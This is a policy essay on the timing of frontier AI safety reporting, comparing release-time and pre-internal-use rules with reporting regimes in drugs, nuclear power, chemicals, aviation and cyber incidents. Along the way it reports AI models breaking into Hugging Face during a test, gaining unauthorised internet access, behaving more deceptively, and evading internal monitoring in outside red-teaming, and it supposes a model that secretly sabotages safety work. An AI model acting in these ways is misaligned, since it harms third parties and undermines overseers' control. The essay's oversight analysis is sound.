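OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. It argues that the federal government has assets no company can match, such as classified intelligence and expertise in weapons. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the lab could release the model anyway.

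Khan, who analysed the plan line by line for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, considers automatic permission after a missed deadline its weakest point, because the rule would constrain labs least when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each needs 30 days per model, and the deadline is also 30 days. If five labs submit models in the same week, three of the models can be released untested. This is a realistic worry because labs often release models around the same time to keep up with one another. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which seems clearly better and would delay a lab by a few weeks at most.

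Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. Khan compares it to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Congress has shown interest in both testing and blocking. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

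| Scheme | Status | What officials are sure to get before release | Can they block the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Nothing specific to the model; the report can appear the same day | No |
| EU code | In force for signatories | The safety framework, but not the Model Report | No, though the Commission can restrict a model later |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary | Nothing; labs can offer up to 30 days before trusted partners | No |
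| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing | No |
| OpenAI's plan | Proposal | A CAISI evaluation, unless it runs late | No |
| Anthropic's plan | Proposal | Test results | Yes |

Officials may have other powers to fall back on. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking ability. But this use of export controls is improvised, and officials need to know about a capability before they can respond this way.

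### The case for waiting until release

A report at release describes the model that people will use. In the illustrative run, the day-120 test took place a third of the way through post-training, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. By day 220 it might succeed in nine of ten, and the lab will have had time to give it better tools and a larger token budget. Negative results are also more trustworthy at release, because nobody has to guess what the remaining training will add. Only a report at release could include the results of an eight-week biology trial of the finished model.

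Testers can also judge the safeguards. A model that could help with a cyberattack is much less dangerous to the public if it reliably refuses, if filters catch the requests that get past the refusals, and if the lab closes the accounts of people who keep trying. Labs finish these safeguards late in development. Testers then have to attack them as a whole, because even a small failure rate can be too high. If the safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An official who has only the day-120 result doesn't know how well the safeguards work and could easily overreact.

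These safeguards protect the public from misuse by customers, but they do little against a thief who copies the weights and trains the refusals away, or against a model that misbehaves while working for the lab. The argument therefore supports reporting at release for capabilities that customers could misuse, but it is much weaker for the other risks.

Waiting until release also reduces paperwork. A lab may train several candidates for each product, then merge, restart or abandon some of them. If it trains eight and releases three, a release-time rule requires three reports on models that matter to the public, rather than eight reports, most of which would soon be obsolete. Release dates are also public, so a regulator can tell when a report is missing.

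These are good reasons to have a report at release, but not to make it the only report. Relying on it alone would make sense if dangerous models caused harm only after release and labs dropped models for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI's experience between July and October 2026 contradicts both assumptions.

### OpenAI, July to October 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident". A rule tied to release would therefore not have required a report beforehand. Hugging Face was not a customer and had no chance to read a transparency report before deciding whether to take the risk.

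According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in, and that executives had called for faster testing. Officials would have needed an earlier report or an on-site inspector to learn of those concerns in time.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a further interruption, a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). After a research model then gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company's *Managing Frontier AI Risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order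 to halt.

In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described three weeks of testing by two outside researchers. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In the illustrative run, this kind of gap would have existed from day 100, four months before a release report was due.

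OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal wrote that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

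A release-time rule might never have produced a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was never released. The FRONTIER Act would require the transparency report on GPT-6.2 to cover assessments of that model, but the text doesn't clearly extend this requirement to a shelved predecessor. Release reports therefore give officials a biased sample, because they cover models that passed the lab's own tests and omit those that failed.

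The case supports testing before release, since OpenAI tested its model, disliked the results and kept it from the public without a legal duty to report. But the weights of a shelved model still exist, so thieves can steal them and staff may keep using the model in research. The finding could also matter to other labs. If a training method made one model more deceptive, a government might want to know before competitors tried something similar.

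### Reporting before staff use the model

A report before internal use would cover more of these cases, since a lab often uses a model internally before it decides whether to sell it. In the illustrative run, it would give officials 60 more days than a release report. Post-training is over by day 160, so the tests are nearly as accurate as they will be at release. The safeguards for customers may not be ready, but staff don't depend on them. Officials would want to know how the lab monitors the model, which systems the model can reach and who can shut it down.

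Labs could draw most of this from work they already do. OpenAI already reviews models before staff use them, and it has introduced safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. By the time of that review, the lab should have a document that covers most of what an official would ask, and sending a confidential copy would take little extra work. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but the reviews themselves cause that delay, whether or not the company sends a copy.

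The FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring such a review. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer uses its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to "internally utilize" it. But officials would receive only a quarterly summary of the risks of internal use, which may arrive weeks after staff have started using the model. Congress could fix this with a short amendment requiring the developer to send the Under Secretary its decision and supporting evidence before internal use begins.

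The start of internal use would be harder to define. On day 130, the illustrative model might already be grading other models' answers or writing practice problems for its own training. Ten researchers might try it as a coding assistant on day 145, and 3,000 employees might get it on day 160. A rule that covered the day-130 uses would require a report on nearly every experiment. If the rule applied only once the 3,000 employees had access, a lab could run thousands of agents on its most sensitive systems without reporting, by classifying the work as research.

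The level of access seems a better trigger for a report than the number of users. A rule could require a lab to report before it first gives a model access to real company code, real accounts or the open internet, except in a contained test. To limit the number of reports, the rule could apply only if the model is materially more capable than the last one the lab reported.

Even a rule requiring a report before internal use would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the models were supposed to be in a contained test. The September incident also involved a research model. In the illustrative run, the lab tests the model for hacking on day 120, which is 40 days before staff get it, and the model could escape that day. Officials would still need to ask about containment earlier, and they could do so when the lab gives notice of the run.

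A report that arrives on the morning of day 160 also gives no warning of anything the model does inside the lab that day, so it needs a waiting period to be useful for internal risks. If the lab had to file 14 days ahead, the report would be due on day 146, with about three quarters of post-training complete. Officials could ask questions while training finished, and the lab could send final test results on day 160. Two weeks is too short for the government to run its own thorough test, but officials would have time to notice that a lab plans to connect a strong hacking model to the internet without monitoring it.

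Reports are of limited use without some power to respond to them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down a dangerous model. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to comply. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems, according to Lieu's office. But the reports it requires are of certain incidents, so the department might still have to wait for something to go wrong.

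In the blueprint text that Khan reproduces, OpenAI itself warns that evaluations at release "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility" into how capabilities develop. It recommends adding periodic outside assessments, with "highly capable internal deployments" among the first priorities.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab could use a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier labs that would include this wait, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

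The wait is meant to stop a lab from relying on a model before anyone understands it. Suppose a new model has a hidden tendency to sabotage safety work. If it starts writing training code for its successor on the first day, the successor may inherit the tendency before testers have found it. A wait gives evaluators two or three months to look for such problems while other staff keep using the previous model.

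How much research a lab loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is. If the model would speed up research by 20%, a lab that waits 90 days loses about 18 days of work at the old pace. If it would double the pace, the lab loses 90 days. The rule therefore slows research most when the jump in capability is largest, which is also when a hidden flaw could do the most damage.

If the wait started at the end of post-training in the illustrative run, the lab could not use the model to help build its successor until day 220 at the earliest, or day 250 with the longer, 90-day wait. Customers get the model on day 220, so with the 90-day wait a rival lab could buy access and use the model for AI research a month before the lab that made it. To prevent this, the law would have to delay the release too, restrict what customers do with the model, or start the wait earlier, perhaps when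 the lab first sends evaluators a nearly finished version.

Evaluators inside the lab could matter more than the wait. They might see the hacking test on day 120 or hear about it informally the next day, and would not depend on the company's lawyers to decide that a duty to report had begun. METR's studies at Anthropic and OpenAI show that outsiders can learn a great deal in a few weeks. But Anthropic could redact METR's public report, so permanent evaluators would need a legal right to report their findings to the government without the lab's permission.

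David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge has some merit, since Anthropic can afford a large compliance department, and Khan warns that compulsory evaluations and audits could act as a tollbooth for a start-up about to reach the frontier. A high threshold would solve much of this problem, because a company that can spend a billion dollars on training can also pay for an evaluation. The wait would mainly affect the leading companies, including Anthropic.

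Another objection is that American labs would lose ground to foreign ones that don't wait. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hurt U.S. competitiveness in AI. A delay of 60 to 90 days with each large advance would add up, and no American law can impose it on a lab in China. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead, which could shrink. The objection is stronger against the wait than against the report, since a confidential report takes very little of a lab's time.

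### The EU's research exemption

In Europe the main objection is that regulators may have no right to information about a model at this stage. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and it separately exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the law therefore does not cover tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

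The exemption has a sensible purpose. Researchers have to build and test things that might be dangerous, and requiring approval or paperwork for each experiment could discourage the tests that reveal problems. On this view, the ordinary law on hacking and damages should cover a lab that breaks into someone else's computers during a test, and the AI Act should apply only once there is a product.

The Commission can find some replies in the text. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model attacking another company's servers is acting outside the laboratory. The lab would answer that it never meant to run a real-world test, and the clause does seem to be meant for planned trials. The Commission can also point out that the duties for models with systemic risk make little sense if they begin only at release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits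 its signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it reaches the market.

The exemption is especially awkward to apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI planned to release it and then decided not to. Read literally, the exemption might end the regulator's right to ask about a model once its developer shelves it for safety reasons, which would be a strange result.

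The question may soon come up in a formal case. The Commission plans to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December 2026. A final answer from the Court of Justice could take years. Until then, a company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could refuse a request for test results and argue that its unreleased model is still research.

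## What do other industries show about when to report?

It is unclear whether the EU can demand information about an AI model before it is finished. In the United States, drug companies, nuclear plant builders and chemical makers must report certain dangers before they have a product to sell, which makes them the closest comparison for a lab in the middle of a training run. Airlines, reactor operators and victims of cyberattacks report later, when something has gone wrong or nearly has, but they provide more of the evidence on whether reporting works.

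*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies reporting systems by seven features: their purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how far the risk has developed, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

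For timing, the most useful of these is how far the risk has developed. A risk starts as a hazard, meaning a dangerous condition in the system, and becomes a "situation" when outsiders are exposed to it. It can then lead to a near miss or actual harm. Wei and Heim find that compulsory reporting generally applies to serious harm. Like the AI incident rules, a law modelled on these systems would not cover the illustrative lab's day-120 finding, because it is only a hazard.

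### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first applies to the Food and Drug Administration. It usually gives the doctors running the trial a brochure listing the drug's known risks. The federal rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires the company to report any suspected reaction to the drug that is both serious and unexpected. A reaction is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or lists it only in a milder or vaguer form. For example, if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the company has to report it.

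The sponsor must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, so a report can be due before the drug has hurt anyone.

The sponsor must report within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies, or within seven days of first receiving the information if it concerns an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. These starting points could be weeks apart. If the illustrative lab had seven days from receiving its test result, it would have to report by day 127. If it had 15 days from its managers' decision on day 148, it would have to report by day 163, three days after staff started using the model. FDA's *IND Application Reporting*, a plain-language summary, counts both periods from receipt, which is stricter than the wording of the rule.

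Reports go to the FDA and to every doctor testing the drug for that sponsor. The FDA can demand more data within 15 days and can stop the trial by imposing a "clinical hold". The doctors can act sooner by watching for the same reaction or taking patients off the drug.

A 1993 trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, shows why a fast report may not be enough. When one of the 15 patients suddenly developed liver failure, the researchers at the National Institutes of Health told everyone to stop taking the drug. Its effects were delayed, so five patients still died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants. Some patients in earlier, shorter trials had also fallen ill, but their doctors had mostly blamed existing disease. Comparing results across those trials might have saved lives that a shorter reporting deadline could not. The current rule, from 2010, requires sponsors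 to report when combined results show that an event is more common among patients taking the drug.

Drug trials also produce too many reports. FDA staff examined a sample of safety reports on experimental cancer drugs and judged only about one in seven informative. Sponsors have little to lose by sending a doubtful report, particularly since the rule lets them deny that the drug caused the harm.

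### Nuclear plants under construction

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reports on nuclear plants that do not yet contain fuel. Under NRC guidance, the holder of the construction permit must report a flaw in design or construction that could make the plant unsafe at any time in its expected life if nobody corrected it. The permit holder must also report a significant breakdown in its quality-assurance programme, even if inspectors haven't found a defective part. NRC staff note that this rule applies only to the permit holder, while a separate rule on defects also covers suppliers.

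The company has up to 60 days from discovery to evaluate a problem, according to the eCFR. An older NRC text gives the company five more working days to inform a director or responsible officer. The NRC must then receive a first notice within two days and a written report within 30, according to the eCFR. If the illustrative lab used all the time these steps allow, its first notice of the day-120 finding would arrive on day 189, about a month after staff began using the model.

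The time limit used to be much shorter. Under NRC (1989) guidance, the company had to make an initial report within 24 hours of identifying a deficiency. A longer evaluation filters out trivial problems, and two months is a small delay on a project that takes a decade. The periods may change again, because the NRC has been reviewing all its regulations in 2026. However, the eCFR text for advanced reactors includes the same two-day notice.

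The NRC uses the reports to decide whether to intervene. In 1978, Consumers Power told the agency that the building meant to house the emergency diesel generators at its unfinished Midland plant in Michigan was sinking faster than expected, because contractors had compacted the soil badly. In December 1979 the NRC moved to stop further soil work until it had approved a repair. The company abandoned the plant in 1984, after years of delays and rising costs. It had reported the problem long before the reactors could have harmed anyone, but too late for a cheap repair, since the building was already standing on the bad soil.

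### Chemicals before and after the first sale

American chemical law requires companies to give an early notice and to report later discoveries. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical, and the agency can restrict or ban the chemical. Like a lab's notice on day 0, the notice gives officials time but may contain little evidence, because the law doesn't generally require a company to test the chemical first.

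The early notice also left out chemicals already on the market. Of about 72,000 chemicals on the EPA's list, 62,000 were in use before the agency began reviewing new ones in 1979, according to *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Enforcement was limited at first, and GAO found that the EPA carried out only 33 of the 318 new-chemical inspections it had planned for fiscal year 1982. Companies did sometimes pay for missing a notice. In a case that began in 1998, Hewlett-Packard paid $112,750 for failing to give one and agreed to audit its other sites, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. The company paid another $600,000, the maximum it had agreed to, for further violations of the chemical law found in the audit.

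The discovery duty covers both old and new chemicals. A company must report "immediately" when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress was responding to manufacturers that had been slow to disclose dangers, such as a rare liver cancer among workers exposed to vinyl chloride. The EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days, up from 15 days until 2003.

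A company doesn't need proof before it reports. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) criticizes some companies for finding serious effects in tests, then deciding not to report them after weighing them against other evidence. The EPA wanted companies to consider reporting cancers, birth defects and nerve damage immediately, without further evaluation. That included effects found at the research stage, even if the company believed that nobody was exposed to the chemical. Under such a rule, a lab couldn't withhold the day-120 result on the grounds that only its testers can use the model.

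### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont had used PFOA, a chemical involved in making Teflon products, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia since 1951. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. The EPA learned of this almost 20 years later, on 6 March 2001. According to the agency's settlement memo, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005), it got the documents from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, rather than from the company.

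The documents also indicated that DuPont had known since 1987 that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. In 1997, under a separate hazardous-waste law, the EPA had asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont replied without mentioning the placenta data.

The EPA calculated that DuPont's maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data was $183.8 million, based on 5,709 days at $25,000 a day and 1,495 days at $27,500. DuPont paid $10.25 million to settle this and seven other counts, and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* gives both figures. The settlement was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, but the cash payment was less than 6% of the maximum for withholding the 1981 data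 alone.

The gap reflects how hard such a case is to prove. DuPont was ready to argue that the 1981 data only confirmed what animal studies had already shown and did not establish a substantial risk. If a judge had agreed that the missing data hadn't directly disrupted the EPA's work, the maximum penalty for that count would have fallen to about $6.1 million. A ruling that limited penalties to the previous five years would have cut it to about $17 million. A lab could similarly argue that its hacking result only confirmed what earlier models could do.

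After officials had the information, it took them years to settle on a safe level of PFOA. Under a 2002 order, DuPont had to provide clean water or treatment where PFOA exceeded 150 parts per billion, although the company's own guideline was 1 part per billion. The EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 in 2006, as the science changed, and to 0.07 in 2017.

DuPont kept reporting late after the settlement. From July 2006, it gave the EPA 176 more submissions on rats that had inhaled various substances. The agency decided that 57 of the studies met its reporting criteria, according to an EPA case record, *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*.

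### Operating reactors and aircraft

An operating reactor has instruments, a licence and written limits, so its staff can recognise many reportable events within minutes. Operators have long had one hour to tell the NRC after declaring an emergency, four hours for events such as a shutdown that the licence requires, and eight hours for problems such as serious damage to a safety barrier. They then file a written report within 60 days. The NRC posts some of the reports that identify manufacturing defects so that other plants can check for the same part, according to its *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*.

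Pilots, controllers and others in aviation can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA rather than by the agency that imposes penalties, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. To qualify for protection from a penalty, a pilot normally has to report within ten days.

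The system grew out of a 1974 crash in which a TWA jet hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it.

Airlines must immediately notify a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board investigates and makes recommendations, but it can't regulate or fine an airline. Wei and Heim argue that this makes companies more willing to take part, which also gives them access to what the board learns. They found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting.

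### Cyber incidents

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that gives listed American companies four business days to disclose a material cyber incident, meaning one that would matter to investors. The period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the break-in. A company that finds intruders on a Monday and decides two weeks later that the incident is material has until that Friday, 18 days after the discovery. Companies must not delay this decision unreasonably, and the Attorney General can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

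A 2022 law, CIRCIA, would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They would have 72 hours to report after reasonably believing that a qualifying incident had occurred, and 24 hours after paying a ransom. CISA could use the reports to warn other likely targets.

The requirement is still not in force. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes another round of public meetings in June. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule that fitted better with other reporting duties. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that aligning the rule with existing requirements had received "a lot of attention", according to Federal News Network's *White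 House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final CIRCIA rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The 72-hour deadline has taken more than four years to write, and AI labs release several generations of models in that time.

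### Does reporting make people safer?

The best quantitative evidence comes from state laws on data breaches. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, probably because companies took more care of data once they knew they would have to admit losing it. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, but the loophole result suggests that the exact definition of a reportable event affects how companies behave.

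Aviation's reporting figures are impressive, although they don't measure safety directly. NASA's system has collected more than two million reports since 1975, some of them about hazards that no other source had revealed. One study estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other sources contribute to the main database, so it may still include a collision that an airline fails to report.

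A voluntary reporting system evidently needs more than a promise of confidentiality to succeed. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's confidential system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A reporting system limited to major harm would have missed almost all of these warnings.

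The EPA had received 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk from chemicals by mid-December 2025, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. Many companies told the agency that their findings had led them to warn workers, change labels or production methods, or stop making a chemical. These responses are encouraging, though the evidence for them comes from the companies themselves. GAO's 1994 report found that the law's high standards of proof usually discouraged the EPA from using its powers to restrict chemicals. Congress strengthened the law in 2016.

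Nobody knows how many chemical studies remain unreported, but the backlog was large enough in 1991 for the EPA to offer a partial amnesty. Companies had complained that high penalties discouraged them from auditing their old files. The EPA set a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. Without the amnesty, the penalty for withholding one study for a year could in theory have exceeded $9 million. By 1996, the EPA had settled with 123 companies on these terms.

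The amnesty later weakened the EPA's case against DuPont, which had taken part in it. The agency had revised the amnesty's terms so often that a judge had "great difficulty making sense of" them, and it dropped part of its claim about contaminated drinking water.

### What carries over to AI

| System | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient and powers | Record | Main limit as a model for AI |
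|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Serious, unexpected reaction, or test results suggesting significant risk | 15 days from determination; 7 from receipt if life-threatening | FDA can stop the trial; doctors can stop treatment | Many uninformative reports | Trials have agreed endpoints and a list of known risks |
| Nuclear construction | Defect that could make the plant unsafe, or quality-assurance breakdown | Up to 60 days to evaluate, then a notice within days | NRC can order changes | Found Midland's bad soil before operation, but after building | Plants have design limits |
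| New chemicals | Plan to manufacture | 90 days before manufacture | EPA can restrict or ban | 62,000 older chemicals escaped the first reviews | A chemical has a fixed identity before production |
| Chemical risks | Evidence that reasonably supports a substantial risk | 30 days | EPA can publish, investigate and regulate | 25,222 notices; DuPont's data came 20 years late | The substance doesn't change after the test |
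| Operating reactors | Emergency or listed event | 1, 4 or 8 hours; written report in 60 days | NRC can intervene and warn other plants | Defect reports shared with other plants | Instruments and licence limits define the event |
| Aviation near misses | Reporter's own choice | 10 days for protection from penalties | NASA removes names and shares lessons | Over 2 million reports; the rail copy failed | Few labs, so sources are easy to guess |
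| Aviation accidents | Accident or serious incident | Immediately | Safety board investigates but can't punish | Companies cooperate to learn the findings | Harm has usually occurred |
| Listed companies' cyber incidents | Company decides the incident is material | 4 business days | SEC and investors | Decision can come weeks after discovery | Effect on investors differs from public danger |
| Critical infrastructure cyber incidents | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 after a ransom payment | CISA can warn others | Rule still pending in November 2026 | A capability is not an incident |

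Drug sponsors can tell that a reaction is unexpected by checking it against a list of expected ones. AI labs have no such list, and they don't agree on how to measure a capability such as hacking.

A lab could still write its own version of the investigator's brochure. Before a training run, it would list what it expects the model to be able to do, how reliably and with what tools, using its previous model as the baseline. It would then report any capability that was missing from the list or stronger than predicted. Following the drug rule would stop a lab from using a vague entry like "cyber capabilities" to avoid reporting. If the lab listed "finds flaws in small programs", a model that broke into a defended network would count as unexpected. The lab also couldn't call this expected on the grounds that all frontier models are good at hacking, since a drug reaction can be unexpected even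 when other drugs of the same class are known to cause it.

Nuclear construction is a less useful guide to reporting capabilities. Engineers at Midland could compare how far the building had sunk with their prediction, but nobody designs a language model to have a particular level of hacking skill. The rule on quality-assurance breakdowns is more useful, because a lab can specify its safeguards precisely even if it can't specify the model. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's testers arrived. If the company had promised such monitoring in a safety plan, a similar rule would have required a report without anyone having to show that a model was dangerous.

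Chemical law comes closest to a discovery rule for AI because it covers evidence of danger before anyone is hurt. But its thirty-day deadline is too long for an AI lab. The lab could report the day-120 finding as late as day 150, ten days before staff start using the model. A model in post-training may also be considerably more capable a month after the test, while a chemical is the same substance in the laboratory and the factory.

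Aviation's promise of anonymity would be hard to keep in AI. Pilots report from many airlines, but only a handful of labs can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, so an official could often guess who sent a report. Wei and Heim add that competition may make AI developers reluctant to share information, and that the industry has almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A confidential channel might work better for individual employees than for companies. An engineer who saw an alarming test result could use it without waiting for the lab to decide that its reporting deadline had started.

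The SEC's approach suits AI capabilities worst, because attackers would learn about a dangerous ability from the public report as soon as investors did. CIRCIA's approach fits better, because companies report to an agency that can warn likely targets, and they must do so once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

The industries also differ in whether companies have to look for danger. A drug company generally can't sell a new drug without running trials, which can uncover side effects. Under EPA guidance, the duty to report chemical risks doesn't require companies to search for information, but deliberately avoiding information is no excuse for not reporting it. The EPA now expects about 552 notices a year from 35 companies. Nearly all come from large and medium-sized firms, which the agency attributes mainly to their ability to pay for toxicity tests. A small firm that never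 tests its chemicals may therefore have nothing to report.

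## How does each timing change what labs do?

If the law requires an AI lab to report the dangers it finds but not to look for them, the lab, like a chemical firm, can avoid the risk of having to report bad news by not testing its products. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for companies that sell ordinary products. Their results help predict how labs would respond to each reporting trigger, though there is still little evidence from AI itself.

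### The economics of testing and disclosure

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; journal version 1985) considers a seller who doesn't know how good its product is but can find out with a free test. If the seller has no duty to disclose the result, buyers still assume it has run the test, because they know the test is free. Sellers with good results publish them, and buyers conclude that those who stay silent got bad results. Sellers with middling results then publish too, so that buyers don't take them for the worst, until nearly every result is public.

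Suppose the law requires sellers to publish the result of any test they run. If a seller publishes nothing, buyers infer that it hasn't tested and treat its product as average. Testing could raise or lower buyers' opinion of the product, with no gain to the seller on average, so the seller may prefer not to test. A duty to disclose can therefore leave buyers with less information than they would have without one.

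Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a more mixed conclusion by assuming that tests cost money, in amounts that vary between firms and that customers can't observe. Each firm starts out knowing no more than its customers about how harmful its product is, but it can run a test and prove the result to them. Customers can't tell whether a silent firm skipped the test or withheld the result, so silence hurts the firm less than it would if everyone knew that testing was free.

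In an invented example, ten million people value a product at anything from $0 to $10, spread evenly, and it costs nothing to make. The product is equally likely to be harmless or to do $4 of harm to every user. If customers know it is harmless, the firm will charge $5 and earn $25 million. If they know it is harmful, the firm earns $9 million, and if they expect the average harm of $2, it earns $16 million. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $17 million on average, compared with $16 million if it doesn't test, so the test is worth only $1 million.

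Under voluntary disclosure, a firm can hide a bad result. If half of all firms test, customers expect about $2.67 of harm from a silent firm, so that firm earns $13.4 million. A firm that tests earns $25 million if it discloses a good result and $13.4 million if it hides a bad one. The test is therefore worth $5.8 million to the firm, almost six times as much as a test whose bad results it would have to disclose.

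Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal the bad news they already have, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and more good news. This trade-off remains if firms are liable only for harm they cause through carelessness. If firms have to pay for all harm, the two rules have the same effect, because customers are compensated and no longer care about the risk.

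The most useful result for AI policy is that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could also control how much firms test. Polinsky and Shavell doubted that regulators know enough to do this well, noting that American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

AI labs' customers have less reason than the buyers in these models to punish a company for staying silent, because most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack wouldn't be the lab's customers. A dangerous capability can also make an AI model more valuable, since a model that is good at hacking is usually good at programming. A report would hurt the lab mainly by causing delays, investigations and lawsuits. But officials could be as suspicious of silence as those buyers, and treat an untested frontier model as if it had failed the test. Anthropic did something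 similar when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability.

### When a test loses money

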